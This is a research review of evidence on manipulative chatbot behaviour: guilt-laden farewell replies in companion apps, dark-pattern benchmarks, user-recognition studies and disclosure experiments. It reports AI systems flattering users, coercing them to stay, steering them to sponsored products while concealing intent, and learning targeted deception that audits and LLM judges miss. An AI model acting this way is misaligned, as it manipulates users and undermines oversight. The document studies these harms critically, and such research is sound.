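The largest body of evidence on real companion apps concerns what happens when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 12% to 23% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in the longest conversations. An app therefore often gets a clear signal that a heavy user is about to leave, while it can still reply.

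They then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. The abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", but GPT-4o played the user. It chatted for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- premature exit, which suggests that the user is leaving too soon
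- fear of missing out, which hints at something the user will get by staying
- emotional neglect, which implies that leaving hurts the chatbot
- pressure to respond, which demands an answer to a question
- ignoring the goodbye and carrying on
- coercive restraint, which describes physically stopping the user or refusing to let them go

The paper's results section reports that 37.4% of replies were manipulative (374 of the 1,000 from the five apps that used these tactics), but its abstract gives 43%. The published counts support the lower figure, and the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, also puts the share at "over one-third". The abstract's figure may come from leaving out Chai, which had the lowest share of the five, since that would raise the total to 43%, but the match may be a coincidence. Including the sixth app, Flourish, which produced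 no manipulative replies, would lower the share to 31%.

The variation between apps matters more than the average. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 27% and Chai 14%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a declared social purpose), shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but one unusual app can't prove that commercial motives explain the other apps' behavior. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulation came from training, system prompts or the personalities that users had written for popular characters, which their audit could not separate.

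About a quarter of the replies from the five apps would still count as manipulation even if the most common tactic, premature exit, were harmless. That includes 50 replies in which the chatbot used coercive restraint. Some readers will think it too strict to code premature exit as manipulation, because friends also say "You're leaving already?" without anyone calling it that.

The abstract mentions four preregistered experiments, with plans recorded in advance, but the paper describes three, so the fourth is presumably the audit. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. They then had to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies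 and rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Inclination to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
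| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with its topic | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral reply | "Goodbye and take care" | None | 0.23 | 46 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The neutral reply in the rating experiment was more curt: "Okay. That's all for now."

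All five tactics kept people longer. The widely quoted "14×" comes from the rise from 0.23 to 3.60 messages, and the ratio is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. The strongest tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds. Participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so some may have had no strong wish to leave. But in the remaining experiment, which had 1,160 participants, the tactic worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

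The content of those extra messages is more revealing than their number. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message. Three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm. Others objected, and one told the chatbot that it was "going to stop existing lol". Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt.

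The angry replies suggest that noticing pressure may not always protect people. These participants noticed and resented it, but they sent another message to tell the chatbot so. A company that rewarded its model for the number of messages users sent would therefore reward it for making them angry. Anger increased the number of messages but not the time spent, so these participants mostly left soon afterwards.

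People who rated the replies found all five tactics more manipulative than the neutral message. Coercive restraint and emotional neglect made them much more inclined to abandon the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally responsible. The fear-of-missing-out message had none of these effects, although it was by far the most effective at keeping people in the chat. A company that monitored only complaints and cancellations would therefore remove coercive restraint but keep the fear-of-missing-out message.

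Curiosity may be easier to counter than the ratings suggest. According to the HBS AI Institute, De Freitas's more recent results show that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to continue a conversation out of curiosity. This is a reason to find out how often users notice this intent without help.

### How audits look for manipulative replies

De Freitas and colleagues could read every reply because they had only 1,200. Auditors who want to compare dozens of models usually send them standard prompts and use other models to judge the answers. Kran and colleagues designed the prompts in *DarkBench* (2025) to draw out six kinds of dark pattern, including sycophancy, bias towards the developer's own brand and attempts to retain the user. The prompts drew out a dark pattern 48% of the time on average across 14 models.

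*DarkBench+*, a successor that Liu, Jing and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026, expanded this to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. They tested nearly 40 models, many of which companies have since replaced. On average, the models produced a dark pattern in response to 28% of the Chinese prompts and 29% of the English ones. The prompts, categories and models all differ from those in the first benchmark, so these rates aren't evidence that models have improved since then.

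User retention was the worst category by a wide margin, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English. Even Claude Opus 4, which had the lowest overall rate, showed it in more than 40% of cases. The models scored only 4% and 2% for anthropomorphisation, or presenting themselves as human-like. The gap suggests that the results depend heavily on how the researchers defined the categories and worded the prompts, since a chatbot that tries to keep a user talking would probably do so partly by seeming human. Kran and colleagues warn that their definitions and prompts may reflect their own biases.

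These percentages also come from prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't measure the share of ordinary conversations that contain manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues' 37% is closer to everyday use, because people do say goodbye, but it covers only that moment.

*DarkBench+* used three models to judge each reply and took the majority verdict. Human experts decided when all three disagreed about the subcategory, and also checked a sample of about 23% of the data. Two of the judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were among the models tested, so they helped grade their own replies. The majority vote limits any resulting bias because one judge cannot decide a case alone.

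Lack of context is a bigger difficulty, because the judges saw only one reply to one prompt. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is unremarkable in a single conversation. It becomes a tactic if the chatbot writes something like it every night at bedtime, but a judge who reads one night's reply can't tell whether that is happening.

A judge can also miss manipulation that looks considerate. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully from their training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, a lie users would soon have discovered. Instead, it learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to spot. A question about the weather in New York looks like good service unless the reader knows that the booking tool has failed and the assistant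 scores better if the user gives up.

Their other remedy, mixing standard safety data into the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the mix. It did improve the models' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The model's written reasoning did not help an auditor much either, because it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

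Manipulation that targets only some users is even harder to detect. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores on the public tests were no different from the original model's. Even if the model manipulates those users in every conversation, an auditor who reads 50 conversations with randomly chosen users has a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of seeing none of them. Reading more conversations would help only if they come from real use, because standard test prompts that contain none of the cues the model responds to will never reveal the behaviour.

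Judges need a clear account of what to look for, and Joshi and colleagues' taxonomy is the broadest attempt at one. They went through existing lists of dark patterns, kept the patterns that could apply to chatbots and looked for examples. The taxonomy has 37 patterns in five areas: exploiting data and memory, misleading information, keeping users engaged at the expense of their autonomy, false emotional connection, and pressure to pay. For example, Meta's chatbot promised a tester that a secret was safe with it, although companies' staff may read chat logs.

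Auditors can use the taxonomy to decide where to look, but not to estimate how common each pattern is. Some entries are warnings about possible future practices. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies deliberately target users at vulnerable moments, and they had not seen a chatbot demand payment to keep a user's stored memories.

Some examples also show that a judge could easily raise false alarms. When a tester asked about furniture for a particular design style, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions and the budget. Joshi and colleagues classify this as "Privacy Zuckering", or prompting people to share more than they intended, though they grant that such questions can be helpful. A judge that applied the definition mechanically would flag questions that any competent interior designer would ask. Distinguishing helpful questions from exploitative ones would require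 information about what the company does with the answers, which the conversation doesn't contain.

### What a notice could refer to

A designer can put a disclosure under a fake countdown timer because the timer appears in the same place for everyone. Manipulation in a chat has no fixed element to label, because the wording changes between users and turns. An assistant might say "You're leaving already?" one evening and offer a selfie the next, and another user may never get either.

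A company could still label the whole system with a statement such as "We train this companion partly on how long people keep talking," which would be true whatever the model wrote next. Users would learn more from this than from a notice that they are talking to an AI, and Joshi and colleagues stress that chatbots can influence people who are fully aware of talking to one. But users would have to work out which messages the training had shaped, perhaps in the middle of a conversation they were enjoying. The company may not know this either. In April 2025 OpenAI could have announced that it was using thumbs-up ratings, but it could not have warned people that the update encouraged impulsive decisions, because its tests had not shown this.

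The alternative, labeling particular messages as they appear, requires a detector that checks every reply. The detector would make the same mistakes as the judges in an audit. It would miss the manipulative reply about the weather in New York and might put a warning on a sensible question about the size of a room.

Some notices can respond to an event outside the model's text, so they don't depend on detecting manipulation in it. If a company has paid for a recommendation, the payment record can trigger a label however the model phrases its advice. Similarly, an app could show "You can close this chat now" whenever a user typed one of the 60 common expressions that De Freitas and colleagues used to identify farewells. This would miss users who leave without saying goodbye, and between 77% and 88% of conversations in their data contained no farewell.

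## Measuring whether users notice manipulation by a chatbot

The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that people seldom notice manipulation by chatbots. Three recent studies are directly relevant, and their results look very different. In one, half the participants recognised flattery from a chatbot, while in another, participants flagged only 4% of flattering messages. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers asked, as with the two surveys on apps and websites.

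### Comparing a manipulative reply with a neutral one

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 over Zoom. Each participant read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, one for each manipulative tactic. Each scenario showed a user's message and two possible replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in random order. The interviewer then asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, so the study measured whether people recognized manipulation when prompted to look for it. Participants had to explain what felt manipulative, but they did not have to name the intended tactic.

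The table covers eight of the tactics. Two of them have two counts because the paper gives different numbers in different places.

| Tactic | Manipulative reply | Recognised by (of 34) | Preferred by those who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand favouritism | Advice on bedroom lighting includes products with prices | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| Simulated intimacy | A Disney princess character makes sexual advances to a 14-year-old | 31 | Not given |
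| Simulated authority | The chatbot poses as a licensed counsellor | 29 | Not given |
| Behavioural profiling | The chatbot brings up personal details from earlier chats | 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Ideological steering | An answer about election rules is politically slanted | 27 | 7 of 27 |
| Interaction padding | A simple coding question gets a very long answer | 19 | Not given |
| Excessive flattery | The chatbot estimates the user's IQ at 130 to 140 | 17 or 25 | 8 of 25 |
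| Opaque sources | The chatbot summarises an article behind a paywall | 15 or 19 | 10 of 19 |

The paper's overall recognition rate of 82.9% is probably too high. It equals 310 of 374 cases, or about nine tactics per person, but the paper also says that participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 tactics on average, which is 68%. The counts for individual tactics support the lower figure. Using the smaller numbers for flattery and opaque sources, the eight tactics in the table add up to 198 cases. Even if all 34 participants had recognised the other three tactics, the total would be 300, still below 310.

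The larger numbers may include people who recognised a tactic late. Whenever a participant saw nothing manipulative in either reply, the interviewer explained the tactic before asking which reply they preferred. Some participants changed their minds at that point.

Even 68% probably overstates how often people recognise these tactics in ordinary use, because participants saw a neutral reply next to the manipulative one and a chatbot's users don't. In one scenario, the chatbot congratulated a user on giving up their medication. A participant found this "heart-warming" and began to doubt it only after reading the more cautious reply. The consent form had also warned participants that some scenarios might contain manipulative behaviour, and after the first scenario they knew what they would be asked.

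Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much easier a side-by-side comparison can make it to recognize manipulation. Someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 can pick the manipulative reply out of a pair 76% of the time. If the same person sees one reply at a time and is cautious enough to flag only 5% of the harmless ones, they will flag only 26% of the manipulative ones. The calculation does not exactly fit the task in the interviews, where participants could also answer "neither", but it shows that a recognition rate of about two thirds in a side-by-side test could be much lower in a real chat.

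Some scenarios were also more blatant than others. Thirty-one participants objected to a sexual advance to a child, but that is so shocking that we can learn little from their reaction about how people respond to a companion that says it will miss them. Each tactic appeared in only one scenario, so the counts depend on the scenario as much as on the tactic.

### Flagging messages during a conversation

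In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They had 150 American adults chat with GPT-4o, first to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the model to use a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies, such as complimenting the user's taste or claiming to remember the smell of bread. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the conversations without knowing which replies were meant to be manipulative, and each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 replies meant to contain one.

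Participants could click a flag on any message they thought contained a dark pattern. Four in five never flagged a manipulative message. Overall, participants flagged 14% of the messages in which the chatbot claimed human memories or sensations, 4% of the flattering ones, and 2% of those that introduced a topic the user had not asked about.

The published averages also imply a rate of about 7% for brand bias, which 91% of Shi and colleagues' participants had recognised. The bias was not equally obvious in all the scenarios. In the Paris chat, the model described one hotel warmly and gave the other a single plain sentence, which looks less like advertising than a list of products with prices does. This probably does not explain the whole difference.

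These rates combine five groups of 30 people, four of which got help from the researchers. The group without help flagged 3.7% of manipulative messages. Two groups that first read definitions of the dark patterns flagged 10% and 11%. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but with so few people per group the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Flags probably undercount recognition, because a participant who is busy choosing a restaurant may notice flattery and not bother to report it. After the chats, the group without help rated the presence of dark patterns at 3.5 on average, on a scale from 1 (very absent) to 7 (very present). Either many of them had a vague suspicion or they chose the middle of the scale because they were unsure. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four participants noticed that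 a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, which is higher than the flagging rates but still low.

Participants did not consistently resist the tactics they noticed most. They flagged the chatbot's claims of human experience more than any other tactic, yet they followed its suggestion 73% of the time after such a claim, compared with 29% after brand bias. Many of the suggestions were harmless, however, and no group used a version of the chatbot without dark patterns, so the experiment does not show how much the dark patterns influenced these rates. One type of warning during the chat reduced the share of suggestions that people followed from 72% to 54% without any clear increase in flagging. This is evidence against the third premise, that disclosure protects people only by making them notice manipulation, unless people noticed manipulation that they did not flag.

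### Why people miss or accept a tactic

Shi and colleagues' interviews help explain the pattern. Participants became suspicious when a reply broke a clear social rule, seemed to be selling something, pried into their lives or wasted their time. Past experience could also make them suspicious. One participant, who had often received links from ChatGPT that did not match its claims, immediately suspected the academic references in another scenario.

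People who missed a tactic often took it for normal chatbot behaviour. They expected an assistant to be polite and agreeable, so they read compliments as courtesy and long answers as thorough. Others missed it because they were concentrating on the task. The padded reply to the coding question still contained the solution, and several participants said afterwards that everything had been fine.

A few participants trusted the chatbot more than themselves. One, who claimed no understanding of how AI works, would have believed the chatbot's estimate that they were among the most intelligent 1–2% of people. But across the whole sample, self-rated knowledge of AI was not clearly related to how well participants recognized manipulation. Knowledge of the subject may matter in some cases, since participants unfamiliar with American elections found it hard to judge whether an answer about ballot deadlines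 was slanted.

Some participants noticed the behaviour but did not call it manipulative, including one who said that an intimate question from the chatbot had "crossed a line". Others weren't sure whether the company had intended it. Experts also have difficulty judging intent. *GUI vs CUI* (Balliu, 2026) describes a study of 69 complaints about chatbots by Traubinger and colleagues, who could not classify 24 of them because a chatbot that keeps returning a customer to the same point may be a deliberate obstacle or just badly built.

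A user who takes a chatbot's compliment as an honest assessment would learn something from a notice that the company trains the chatbot to please people, but a programmer who only wants to fix a bug may not read the notice.

Participants sometimes preferred the manipulative reply even when they had recognised the tactic. This happened in 57 of the 310 cases (18.4%) that Shi and colleagues counted as recognised. One participant did not fully believe a flattering IQ estimate but wanted a definite number. Another thought an unexpected personal question would make a chat more fun.

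The most popular of these replies was the summary of the paywalled article. One participant admitted that such summaries might be bad for society but still preferred to have one. The summary mostly harms the publisher, and it is debatable whether it manipulates the user at all. A user who knowingly chooses it is therefore not a good example of disclosure failing to protect people.

In the other 82% of cases, participants who recognised a tactic did not prefer the manipulative reply. This is mild evidence that noticing matters. It would be stronger with a comparison to people who missed the tactic, since they may have preferred the neutral reply just as often because it was shorter or more useful. Participants also gave up nothing by rejecting a reply shown on a slide.

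Unlike a web page, a chat lets users defend themselves by objecting. After seeing the lighting advice, one participant planned to tell the chatbot that they did not want to buy anything. Others thought they could only stop using it.

### The same tactic on a web page and in chat

To find out whether conversation itself makes manipulation harder to notice, researchers need to present the same tactic both in a chat and on a web page. Balliu did this in a diploma thesis at TU Wien. Twenty-two people looked at 16 mock-ups of shopping situations. These covered four dark patterns, each shown in both formats, and each version had a neutral counterpart from a different invented company.

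The situations were cancelling a subscription (obstruction), refusing a discount or turning off recommendations (confirmshaming), buying or returning a product (forced action), and booking tickets or travel with fees that appeared late (sneaking).

After each mock-up, participants answered an open question about whether anything had stood out. They then rated the experience on several scales, including how manipulative it felt. The table shows how many gave a manipulation rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and how many named the tactic in their own words. The second number excludes everyone who wrote "nothing" or similar.

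| Dark pattern | Felt manipulative, web page | Felt manipulative, chat | Named it, web page | Named it, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | 59% | 86% | 9 of 12 | 16 of 16 |
| Confirmshaming | 64% | 59% | Not given | Not given |
| Forced action | 41% | 27% | 7 of 11 | 3 of 12 |
| Sneaking | 55% | 77% | 8 of 13 | 10 of 14 |

Only forced action was clearly harder to spot in chat. On the web page, customers had to create an account before they could buy anything, and the form asked for a phone number and date of birth all at once. In the chat, the chatbot asked a customer who wanted to return a product for an email address, a phone number, a product rating and more, one question at a time. Three of the 12 people who commented on the chat (25%) named the forced data collection, compared with 7 of 11 for the web page (64%, though the thesis gives 74%). Four people praised the chatbot,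 and one called it "very smart and efficient".

Obstruction and sneaking had the opposite result. Participants trusted the company less, were more frustrated and were less willing to come back when a chatbot used these tactics. Balliu suggests that people apply social rules to anything that talks to them, so they find a chatbot rude if it ignores a request to cancel, and they expect a price it quotes to be the full price. The chat history also kept every evasive answer on the screen, whereas each page of the website replaced the one before.

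Balliu's study is small. The difference in manipulation ratings for forced action is nine people against six. Participants were mostly under 25, came largely from the researcher's network, and looked at static pictures in which they could not lose money or give away data. The consent form also told them that some designs might be manipulative.

The website and chatbot versions of a tactic also differed in strength. A shop has some reason to ask what was wrong with a returned product, so people may have objected less to the chatbot's questions because some were reasonable. In the obstruction scenarios, the customer had to get through four screens on the website but seven turns with the chatbot.

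All participants saw the scenarios in the same order, which may also have affected the results. They saw forced action fourth in chat and ninth on the web page, after more practice. They saw obstruction first on the web page and fourteenth in chat, so practice could also explain why more people objected to the chatbot. The sneaking comparison is the most convincing of the three in this respect, because participants judged the chat version more harshly even though they saw it first.

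The study also shows why researchers should not rely on people's memory of what they noticed. At the end, Balliu explained the four dark patterns and showed the manipulative mock-ups again. For each one, participants said whether they had described the problem earlier, saw it only now or still saw nothing manipulative. Before the explanation, they had rated the mock-ups as manipulative in 58.5% of cases. Afterwards, they said in 85.2% of cases that they had seen the problem earlier or saw it now.

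Much of that increase is doubtful. In 35 of the 176 cases, participants said they had described the problem earlier, although they had given a manipulation rating of 3 or less. Tiredness may partly explain these answers, since participants who chose "I can see it now" had to write an explanation. For forced action in chat, the rate rose from 27% to 82%, but Balliu's correction for inconsistent answers reduces the gain to nine points, or two people. That is very little evidence that naming a tactic helps people see it.

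Chatbots may also get more personal data out of people than forms do. Adam and Benlian tested this in 2024, according to Balliu, in a field experiment with 386 people and an online experiment with 182. In the online experiment, 4% of people gave their email address to an ordinary web form, compared with 32% in the most effective conversational version, which asked its questions turn by turn and offered some information before asking for any. Turn-by-turn questions alone raised the rate to 11%, or about three more people in groups that averaged 45. Most of the increase therefore appeared only when the system also offered information first, a technique that could probably work outside a chat.

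Adam and Benlian did not measure whether anyone recognised the requests as manipulative. Their result and Balliu's together don't establish that chatbots extract more data while fewer people notice, because the two studies used different requests and no single experiment has shown both effects.

Research on voice assistants allows a rough estimate of sensitivity because it included honest examples. Balliu reports that Owens and colleagues tested 93 people, who called deceptive voice scenarios problematic in 41% of their answers and honest ones unproblematic in 85%. The false alarm rate was therefore at most 15%, which implies a d′ of at least 0.8. Di Geronimo and colleagues' videos of apps gave a d′ of 0.96. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because a scenario can be problematic without being manipulative, but they don't suggest that people are much worse at judging manipulation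 when it is spoken.

### Which tactics go unnoticed

The second premise is too broad. People tend to notice a chatbot's tactic when it gets in their way, costs them money or breaks an obvious social rule. In Balliu's study, participants objected to blocked cancellations and late fees at least as often in chat as on a web page. They also had little trouble spotting a false claim to be a counsellor, at least when the alternative was next to it.

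Low recognition is much more plausible for tactics that resemble good service. Half of Shi and colleagues' participants missed the flattery even with a neutral reply for comparison, and nearly half missed the padding. In a live chat, people flagged almost no flattery. Forced data collection probably belongs in this group, although the evidence comes from one small study with imperfectly matched examples. Product recommendations are harder to classify, because nearly everyone recognised a list of products with prices but few people flagged a warmer description of one hotel.

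For forced data collection, a notice could show users which information is optional. A customer returning shoes cannot tell which of the chatbot's questions are necessary, but would know that the phone number was optional after reading "You can return this without giving a phone number."

It is less clear what these findings mean for AI companions. Shi and colleagues recruited people who used chatbots in general, Balliu recruited online shoppers, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave people two practical tasks. Participants in the study by De Freitas and colleagues rated manipulative farewells as more manipulative than a neutral one, but only when the researchers asked. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may have learned to recognise its habits, or may be too used to them to notice.

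## Testing whether a disclosure reduces a chatbot's influence

Three experiments published in 2026 varied the notice people saw while keeping the AI's behaviour the same or nearly the same. Together they cover disclosures of identity, sponsorship and intent, and bear on the last two premises of the pessimistic argument.

### Why a notice might work

The usual reason for expecting a disclosure to work comes from consumer psychology. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them, and use this knowledge to adjust their opinion of a product and its seller. For example, a customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment but see it differently after learning that the assistant works on commission. A disclosure could help by bringing such knowledge to mind at the right moment. Coping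 doesn't always mean resisting, since a customer can recognise a sales pitch and still decide that a coat is worth the money.

Researchers have tested disclosures mostly on native advertising, which imitates the posts or articles around it. Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017), in *This Post Is Sponsored*, showed people a Facebook post from either a celebrity or a brand, with or without the word "Sponsored". The label helped people recognise the post as advertising only when it came from a celebrity, presumably because readers already know why a brand posts about its own product. People who recognised the advertising trusted the post less and were less inclined to like or share it.

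In two small experiments, van Reijmersdal, Fransen and colleagues found that readers also responded to disclosures on sponsored blogs with counterarguments and negative feelings, which made the blogs less persuasive (*Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content in Blogs*, 2016).

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of dozens of papers. On average, disclosures lowered people's opinion of the sponsored brand. Recognising that the content was advertising made people more likely to remember the brand but did not change their opinion of it, whereas understanding that the content was meant to persuade them did. If the same holds for chatbots, telling users what the system is may reduce its influence less than telling them its purpose.

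Many advertising labels fail because people don't see them. *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, a review of 21 studies by Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, found that awareness of disclosures was rather low, though people who were aware of a disclosure used their persuasion knowledge. The AI experiments used prominent notices, so they mostly test how a disclosure affects people who have had a good chance to see it.

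### Telling people that an AI wrote the message

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested an identity disclosure on written messages. In 2024, the researchers asked 1,601 Americans to read an AI-generated argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They chose policies that people rarely discuss, so that participants would be open to persuasion. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text. Some were told that an "expert AI model" had generated it, others were told that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

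The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label made no measurable difference. Support was an estimated 0.11 points higher with the label than without it (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label might have removed up to about 18% of the effect, but probably not more.

Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it. Without a label, only 31% thought that an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. Most readers of the AI label therefore learned something new and believed it, but the label did not change how much the argument persuaded them.

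This may have been a reasonable response. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument doesn't become worse because a machine wrote it. The label's wording may also have made the AI's messages more persuasive, because "expert" suggests competence. A label that only said "AI-generated" could have a different effect. Older participants were persuaded about three points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert, but that result comes from one of several subgroup comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

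Identity labels do matter for some kinds of content. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images modestly reduced people's belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence of an event only if somebody was there to take it, so an AI label removes the main reason to believe the image. An argument about drug imports doesn't depend on its author in that way.

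There are also exceptions among written messages and conversations. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 people, in which talking to a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and reduced it more when participants thought they were talking to a human. Both studies tested messages meant to correct false beliefs, so an identity disclosure that reduces an AI's influence will not necessarily leave people better informed.

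### Labelling sponsored recommendations

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a sponsorship disclosure in an online bookshop. They recruited 2,012 American eBook readers, who could choose one book from about 5,500 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and others asked a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and showed five suggestions at a time. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

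In one group, the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other chatbot groups, it had instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored book. One of these groups got a sponsorship disclosure, with a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In another, the chatbot also had instructions to avoid making anyone suspicious.

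After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. Each participant's detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table gives the average across all participants.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
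| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot, no disclosure | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The instruction to persuade made a very large difference, while the chatbot format itself made little. The warning and label roughly doubled detection accuracy, but more than half of the people who got them still chose a sponsored book. The 5.7-percentage-point difference between the groups with and without disclosure was not statistically significant.

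Measuring the chatbot's influence requires subtracting the sponsored choices that would have happened anyway. Someone who picked at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. With the persuading chatbot, people chose one 61.2% of the time, or 41.2 points above chance. The disclosure lowered this excess to 35.5 points, a drop of 5.7 points, which removed about 14% of the chatbot's influence.

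This estimate is uncertain, because the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 12.6 points to an increase of 1.1. The disclosure could have removed almost a third of the excess or none of it, though it is unlikely to have removed half. Salvi and colleagues also ran the two groups in separate studies, the one without a disclosure in January 2026 and the one with a disclosure in February. They recruited both groups in the same way, but a difference between the samples could have made the effect look smaller or larger than it was.

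The label may have had little effect partly because it drew attention to the sponsored book and not to how the model described the alternatives. Without a disclosure, the models wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They described the other books flatly or added off-putting caveats. Readers were more likely to choose the sponsored book in conversations where the model did more of this. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. But a reader who saw the label and discounted the praise for the sponsored book still had only a few lukewarm words about each alternative.

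The chatbot could also use the disclosure as a selling point. In the labelled group, the models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or especially relevant. Otherwise, they used much the same tactics as in the group without a label.

The detection accuracy of 35.1% does not measure how many people noticed the label. The survey asked about "bias", and someone might see that a book is sponsored without thinking the advice biased. Participants did not have to say whether they remembered the label, so the experiment can't separate people who overlooked it from people who saw it but did not connect it with the chatbot's descriptions, or who made the connection and wanted the book anyway.

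Wanting the sponsored book despite the label was often sensible. Participants did not expect to pay for it, and it was chosen at random from the five books that best matched their request. Unlike the people offered a bad deal in Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment, they had little reason to think the sponsored book was worse than the other four.

Salvi and colleagues tested whether people valued the book they had chosen by offering them a dollar instead. In the groups that the chatbot tried to persuade, about 38% kept the book, with or without the disclosure. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by 5.2 percentage points in the group without a disclosure and by 5.0 points in the group that had already seen the warning and labels. If the labels had told people everything they cared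 about, fewer people in the labelled group should have changed their minds after the explanation. A more detailed disclosure might therefore have had some effect, but probably a modest one, since most people who had kept their book did so again.

Telling the models to hide their persuasion weakened it more than the label did. The excess over chance fell from 41.2 to 20.7 points because the models praised the sponsored books less and described the others more fairly. A company that worries about customers noticing may lose some sales, but it could still influence many people, and fewer than one in six of them would report any bias.

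### Revealing the chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared an identity disclosure with an intent disclosure in a single experiment. In July 2026, each of 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. The chatbot argued for the policy with facts and evidence, under instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants had to complete two rounds of conversation and could continue for up to six. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

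A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card saying that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person, and a banner repeating this above and below the chat. The card and banner follow the approach of the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

The remaining third saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. They read that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it had been told to conceal this. The card also quoted the chatbot's actual instructions and listed its methods, such as presenting data and expert opinions. The banner repeated that the chatbot was there to change their opinion. Both cards stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds before participants could continue. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant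 had seen, so it could not adapt to the notice.

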